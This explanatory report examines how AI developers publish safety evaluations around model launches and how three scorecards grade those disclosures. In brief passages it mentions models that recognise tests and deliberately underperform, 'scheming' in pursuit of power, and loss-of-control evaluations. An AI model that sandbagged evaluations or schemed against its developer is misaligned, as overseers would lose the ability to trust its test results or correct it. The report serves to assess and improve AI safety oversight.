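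| 49. Risks: external reproducibility | "We do not publicly disclose this information" | 0 |
| 50. Pre-deployment risk evaluation | A long description of its outside testing programme | 0: no names |
| 51. External risk evaluation | It hired outside testers but doesn't disclose the exact number | 0: no statistics |

Indicator 47 covers only which risks the company considered, so it isn't one of the nine evaluation indicators. Google also received no credit for the two indicators on mitigations. It had compared the safety of different Gemini models, but not of one model with and without its safeguards, and it declined to let outsiders repeat the tests, for safety and security reasons.

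Google lost the point for risk results because it had published separate results for only four of its ten listed risks and needed six. The scorers accepted its results on all four severe risks (biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deception), but for the six kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and harassment, Google had published only combined results. The scorers didn't mention that the results were late. OpenAI earned the point for o3 after listing three risks, and Google would apparently have earned it with the same late documents if it had listed only the four severe risks.

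The scorers didn't mention timing when they scored capabilities either. The figures in Google's answer, such as 83.0% on a science benchmark, come from the May card and describe the May version. Google had also published benchmark results in March, and under a strict reading those would probably have earned it the point instead.

The scorers may have accepted Google's view that the release came in June, or they may not have checked the dates. Both explanations are possible because the criteria don't define release. The deadline for results was a model's "initial release" in the first edition and is just "release" in the 2025 edition. For a separate indicator on release stages, the index team acknowledges that release "falls along a spectrum", and its sample answer lists stages from an internal test through a public preview to general availability. The team doesn't say which stage sets the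 deadline for evaluation results.

The index is also published too rarely to catch most delays by itself. By the time of scoring, a developer that published its results three months late looks the same as one that published them on launch day, unless someone looks up the dates. The team could fix this with little work by measuring delays from the first day the public could use a model and printing that date beside the date of the results.

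Google disclosed that it had paid its outside testers, that they chose their own methods and wrote their reports independently, and that they could turn off safety filters, but it did not name them. OpenAI named its testers but did not disclose the terms of their work. Both companies scored zero, although their answers together show roughly what the indicator requires.

### GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Grok

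In April 2025, OpenAI also released a model, GPT-4.1, without a safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. In Google's May comparison, o3 did score higher on SWE-bench Verified, with 69.1% to GPT-4.1's 54.6%. The White House pledge covered only models that went beyond the state of the art, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the pledge didn't apply to GPT-4.1.

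This reason is flawed because a model that is less capable than its maker's best can still be more dangerous than any model in the same product line that its maker has reported on. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which it would have withheld the model. As Kahn and Nolan point out, the public couldn't know whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level. OpenAI had also published its report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up its findings, weeks after releasing the tool.

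Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's April card, and safety researchers criticised it for the same lack of detail. Fortune's articles on these launches don't include a reason from Meta. Meta never followed the card with a technical report, which is a bigger problem than a delay. Late publication has a further drawback for a model with open weights, since a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

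xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 without risk results, and the closest thing to a reason is its draft safety policy, which covered only future models. It launched Grok 4 in July. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date August 20, about six weeks later, although the card gives this as the date of its last update, so there may have been an earlier version. In the card, xAI describes its approach to two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control.

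These companies had different reasons for similar gaps, and each reason depended on a definition the company chose. Google said its model wasn't final, OpenAI said its model wasn't at the frontier, and xAI's policy did not yet apply.

### What the law requires at launch

Two sets of rules now limit that choice. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

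| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties for companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue | For the safety chapter, models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Public | A report with the model's intended uses and restrictions and, from the larger companies, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | If necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, a summary of the company's report on the model, with high-level results and safeguards |
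| Regulators only | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, and reports of serious safety incidents | The full report on the model, including detailed evaluation results, and reports of serious incidents |
| Deadline for the report on a model | When the company deploys a new or substantially modified model, or earlier | When the company places the model on the EU market, with up to 15 working days' grace if it files an interim report |

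Neither California's law nor the EU AI Act applied to the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both would have made Google's position harder to defend. Under California's law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to claim that exception for an "experimental" release, but this would be difficult if it was also offering the model to students across the country. The AI Act applies from the first time a company supplies a model for use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge, so calling the release a preview probably wouldn't help.

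A company can satisfy California's rule with a model card of any length. Google's April card would probably have failed because it had no results on catastrophic risks. The May card, which has a one-page table of those results, would probably have been enough. Companies may also remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security if they describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

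Under the European code, a company sends the EU's AI Office the evidence behind its decision to release a model, while the public may get only a summary. This helps safety because officials can ask about tests that would be dangerous to publish. But it does little for a company's score on a transparency index, which gives no credit for private disclosures. The code also binds only its signatories. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

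Neither set of rules requires developers to publish their test code, their train-test overlap or the terms on which outsiders tested their models, all of which most companies failed to disclose in the 2025 index. California asks about the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but a company could answer without naming them.

### Launch reports in 2026

Google had started to publish more promptly before California's law took effect. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated November 18, 2025, the day the model launched, and Google published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. In *Gemini 3*, a detailed review on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz still found the safety report "highly frustrating to read" because Google repeatedly withheld key information or made it hard to understand. He didn't think the model posed a severe safety problem.

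Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach to Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13, 2026, the date on the model's card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with seven for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. Another section covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them, which would make a reassuring score worthless. Google's 2025 reports gave only the company's own results in their chapters on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, though outsiders had also tested for those risks.

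OpenAI now publishes safety reports on at least some models below the top of its range. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers unsafe requests, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, hidden instructions and health questions. GPT-4.1 had no system card a year earlier.

xAI has moved furthest since Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and describes methods and results for tests on weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. Grok 4.20 is no longer xAI's newest model.

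Google's next launch is harder to assess. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a cheaper model with "frontier-level intelligence" for coding and analysis on November 18. Five days later, Google DeepMind's list of model cards still had no entry for it. Google may have published Neon's safety results elsewhere or been slow to update the page, or it may consider Neon covered by the Argon report under its policy of one detailed report per family. However, the list has sixteen other Gemini entries dated 2026, including separate cards for 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, so Google usually gives each model its own card.

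If a card for Neon appears on the list later, readers may not be able to tell when Google first published it. The list gives one date per card, which can be the date of the latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it shows only June 27, 2025, and omits the card from April.

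## Safety scorecards that grade the same disclosures

Two other scorecards use much of the same published material as the transparency index, but they judge how well companies handle the dangers of their models as well as what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The other scorecard is AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks what AI companies do about safety.

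### Who gives the grades

Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute's staff collected the evidence, which included model reports, company policies, news articles and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance.

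Each indicator in this index groups evidence and carries no points. Each expert read the evidence for the domains they knew about, decided how much each indicator mattered, and gave every company a letter grade in each of those domains. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

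AI Lab Watch (2025) lists actions that companies can take to improve safety and scores seven companies from 0 to 100% in seven categories. Stein-Perlman does the grading alone, using public information. Risk assessment has the largest weight, 27%, and sharing information about risks has 8%. The rest goes to areas such as security, safety research and preventing "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims to gain power. Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls".

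Evaluation counts for about 9% of a company's total score in the transparency index, 17% in the AI Safety Index and 27% in AI Lab Watch.

### What the panel looks for in an evaluation

The AI Safety Index has six indicators under Risk Assessment. The table gives the evidence for the 2026 edition.

| Indicator | What the institute's staff found |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported tests on biological weapons, hacking and AI research. xAI reported none on AI research, and the other four companies reported almost nothing. |
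| Elicitation | The same four described attempts, tools or versions of the model without safeguards. xAI mentioned only the last of these. |
| Human uplift trials | No company reported one for the model under review. |
| Independent review of the company's evaluations | No company reported one. |
| Outside testing before release | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported some. |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Anthropic offered up to $35,000 and OpenAI $25,000 for a way around their biological safeguards. xAI's programme excluded the model's behaviour. |

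The transparency index leaves out elicitation. The institute's staff recorded, for example, that Meta reported results on one hacking benchmark for between one and 30 attempts. An expert who thinks such details matter can give credit for them.

The panel also ignores results that the transparency index would count. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find flaws in real software. The staff noted that this result was unrelated to risk assessment, presumably because Z.ai presented it as an achievement. It could have helped Z.ai earn the transparency index's point for capability results.

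A human uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. One expert called the lack of such trials "a big threat vector". The criticism is a little harsh on Anthropic, which ran none on Claude Opus 4.7, the model under review, but ran two on its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Trials with human volunteers are slow, and companies replace their models every few months.

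The zero for independent review may also need a qualification. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside reviews of how the company evaluates and interprets risk. OpenAI may not have commissioned one for GPT-5.5, the model the panel graded. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor will check whether they complied with the law, not whether each test was any good.

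### How the grades moved

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covered six companies. Anthropic ranked first with a C, Meta failed, and no other company scored above a D+, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a thread on the DeepLearning.AI forum. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer 2026 edition have comparable domains.

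| Company | Risk Assessment, Dec 2025 | Risk Assessment, July 2026 | Information Sharing, Dec 2025 | Information Sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | B | B− |
| Google | C+ | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D− | D+ |
| xAI | D | D− | C | D |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | C− | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba | D | F | D+ | D |
| Mistral | – | F | – | D− |

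Only Meta improved on risk assessment. It had published a short card for Llama 4, but for its 2026 model, Muse Spark, it published a safety report with separate chapters on biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control.

The fall from B to C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 described some of its tests more fully than the o3 report had, and the institute credits OpenAI with leading the domain in 2026. One possible reason is that the grading scale combines the quality of the tests with the danger of the model, so a grade can fall if models grow more dangerous and the testing stays the same. An A requires excellent evaluations and a model with "no serious harm potential". A B requires serious harms to be "well-controlled", and a C requires them to be "mostly controlled".

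The panel is also small. It has seven experts, one of whom was new in 2026, and not every expert grades every domain. If four experts grade a domain and one marks a company down by a full letter, the average drops by 0.25 on a scale where most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart.

Overall grades can also mislead by making a small change look large. The institute seems to round letter grades down, so OpenAI dropped from C+ to C when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

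xAI's D− partly reflects which model the panel graded. The evidence came from the card for Grok 4.1, published in November 2025. xAI had published a fuller report on Grok 4.20 in April 2026, well before the institute stopped collecting evidence in June.

The Information Sharing grades measure almost nothing about evaluations, despite the name. The ten indicators cover matters such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its model, signs voluntary codes, reports incidents, supports safety laws and answers the institute's survey, but none covers publishing test results.

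### Who decides what outside testers can publish

The survey has revealed facts that the companies' own reports omitted. In the summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute printed OpenAI's answers about o3. OpenAI wrote that testers needed its approval to publish anything from the period before release. It said it had paid some private consultants, but that payment did not depend on their findings. OpenAI and the testers had agreed on the excerpts that appeared in its system cards, "with OpenAI having the final say".

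OpenAI might have earned the transparency index's point for pre-deployment evaluation by copying these answers into its transparency report.

xAI may have missed the same point in a similar way. It told the institute that it had commissioned no independent testing before release. The same plain statement about Grok 3 would have earned the point. Zhipu AI, as Z.ai was then called, ticked "yes" and explained that it intended to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name.

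More companies have answered since. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five took part in the winter edition. Five also answered in the summer of 2026, including Meta but not xAI. The next table combines the 2026 answers with what the institute's staff found in the model reports.

| Company | Outside testers it named | Publication of findings from before release | Payment |
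|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The UK AI Security Institute | Testers can publish after Anthropic has reviewed and possibly redacted the text | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Seven, including SecureBio, Apollo Research and the US and UK government institutes | Testers need OpenAI's approval | Offered to all, and some decline |
| Google | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Google publishes its own summary | Yes |
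| Meta | Eight, including SecureBio, Apollo Research and Irregular | Not specified | Not specified |
| Z.ai | None, since it commissioned no testing | – | – |

OpenAI and Google both say that payment doesn't depend on the findings, and both claim the final say over what goes into their model reports. A company normally controls its own documents, so this is less worrying than any limit on testers publishing elsewhere would be. OpenAI points out that METR has published elsewhere and has said that OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions. But readers see only the reports that OpenAI approved, so they can't tell whether it ever refused approval.

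OpenAI also says that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. This may be one reason its o3 report named the two government institutes without giving any of their results.

In its answers on independence, OpenAI lists the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it and no commercial dependence on it. It leaves Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio off both lists, although it says that none of them has a role in its governance. OpenAI finished its outside tests after many of its own staff had started using the model, whereas Meta finished its outside tests before that point.

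In the May 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman could find only one recent case of a company giving outsiders access before release, when Google shared a restricted version of its model with the British institute. There has been real progress since then. Google still declined to name its testers to the team behind the transparency index in 2025, but it named three in 2026.

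Testers' freedom to publish has improved less. In September 2024, Stein-Perlman's *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* urged developers to let testers publish their results. None of the four companies that used outside testers in 2026 says that those testers can publish pre-release findings without the company's involvement.

The institute can't verify the answers and has to assume they are true. It also seems to have made at least one mistake in printing them. When asked whether it had released the same version of its model that it tested, OpenAI appears to reply with a paragraph about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plainly Google's answer.

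### AI Lab Watch's scores

In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave these scores to the seven companies it covers.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Sharing risk information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 44% | 35% |
| Google | 21% | 29% | 13% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 32% | 32% |
| Meta | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| xAI | 3% | 1% | 28% |
| Microsoft | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI scores higher than Google in both categories that bear on evaluation but lower overall. Google's leads in safety research (56% to 37%) and planning (26% to 0%) are worth about four points in the weighted total, more than OpenAI's lead elsewhere.

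Stein-Perlman rebuilt the AI Lab Watch scorecard from scratch in May 2025, so the earlier scores aren't comparable. According to the institute, the last update was in September 2025. The scorecard therefore can't show how much the 2026 reports have improved.

### Three rankings of the same companies

Six companies appear in all three scorecards. The table uses the 2025 transparency index, AI Lab Watch from July 2025 and the AI Safety Index from December 2025, which are close enough in time to compare.

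| Company | Transparency index: total | Transparency index: evaluation points (of 9) | AI Lab Watch: overall | AI Lab Watch: risk assessment | AI Safety Index: overall | AI Safety Index: Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | 27% | 44% | C+ | B |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 21% | 29% | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 4 | 17% | 32% | C+ | B |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | 1% | 0% | D | D |
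| Meta | 31 | 1 | 5% | 1% | D | D |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 3% | 1% | D | D |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have the three highest totals in every scorecard. Two random rankings of six companies would have the same top three only one time in 20. But the scorecards aren't fully independent, because the institute's evidence includes safety benchmarks from the Stanford centre that houses the transparency index, as well as Stein-Perlman's records of safety research.

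The three agree more closely on evaluation than their totals suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three, while DeepSeek, Meta and xAI are level or nearly level at the bottom. DeepSeek's total in the transparency index is more than twice xAI's, but the difference comes from subjects other than evaluation.

Google is the exception, with a single evaluation point, the same as xAI, even though the expert panel and Stein-Perlman both put it much closer to the leaders. Most of this difference comes from the yes-or-no rule, which gave Google no point for its results on severe risks because they covered too few of its listed risks. The panel and Stein-Perlman could give partial credit, and they care far more about weapons and hacking than about hate speech. Their view of Google is probably the better guide for a reader worried about catastrophe. The transparency index's zero is still useful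 to someone who wants to know how often the model produces harassment, because Google hadn't published that figure.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the top three companies in the transparency index, aren't in either safety scorecard. The institute mainly selects companies with the most capable models, plus at least one from each of three continents. The panel probably wouldn't have given IBM a good grade, because IBM disclosed nothing about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

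The transparency index and Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch also differ on whether disclosure is always good. The index rewards a developer for releasing its model's weights. AI Lab Watch expects developers to prepare to guard weights against even the most capable thieves, and to share information about risks while keeping some capabilities research private.

### Can anyone check a judgement?

A company that receives a C+ from the institute can't find out exactly why, because each expert uses different weights and the individual grades are confidential. The transparency index, by contrast, gives companies the criterion and the scorers' reason for each lost point, so they can dispute the score.

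The institute publishes the evidence it gave the experts, so readers can grade the companies themselves. Experts can also notice problems that no fixed question covers. One expert complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they chose the risks. The transparency index has the same weakness. The expert method is therefore good at finding flaws in a set of evaluations but poor at measuring small changes from one year to the next.

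AI Lab Watch gives exact weights, but the scores are one person's opinion. Announcing the rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted, "I don't feel great about the numbers". One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and got no answer in the discussion. Another asked why the site then had so many numbers, and Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. That seems right for large gaps, such as 44% against 1% on risk assessment, but less convincing for the three points between OpenAI and Google.

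Both safety scorecards also have to decide how to grade a company that publishes nothing. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck writes that a company with bad practices gains by keeping quiet if graders use their best guess, but people who know the company can dismiss the grade if graders assume the worst. (Buck works at Redwood, which also reviews AI companies' safety work.) AI Lab Watch at first marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some Google DeepMind staff told others that this made the scorecard less credible to them.

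The transparency index avoids this problem by scoring only disclosure. Its defenders can reply to the objection that it rewards weak tests by saying that other people can judge a test once it is public, as the institute's panel does. DeepSeek and Mistral had published nothing on dangerous capabilities, so the panel could do little except fail them.

### Harm after release

All three scorecards rely heavily on tests run before release, which can only predict harm. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what 13 organisations disclose about the effects of their models once people use them. The non-profit reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

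It rated the leading organisations' progress as "significant" on sharing usage data and "moderate" on sharing research into social effects, incident reports and user feedback. The other organisations made limited progress on incident reports, and their rating for usage data appears as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. Without better figures on incidents, outsiders can't check whether a model that passed its developer's safety tests went on to cause the harms those tests were meant to catch.
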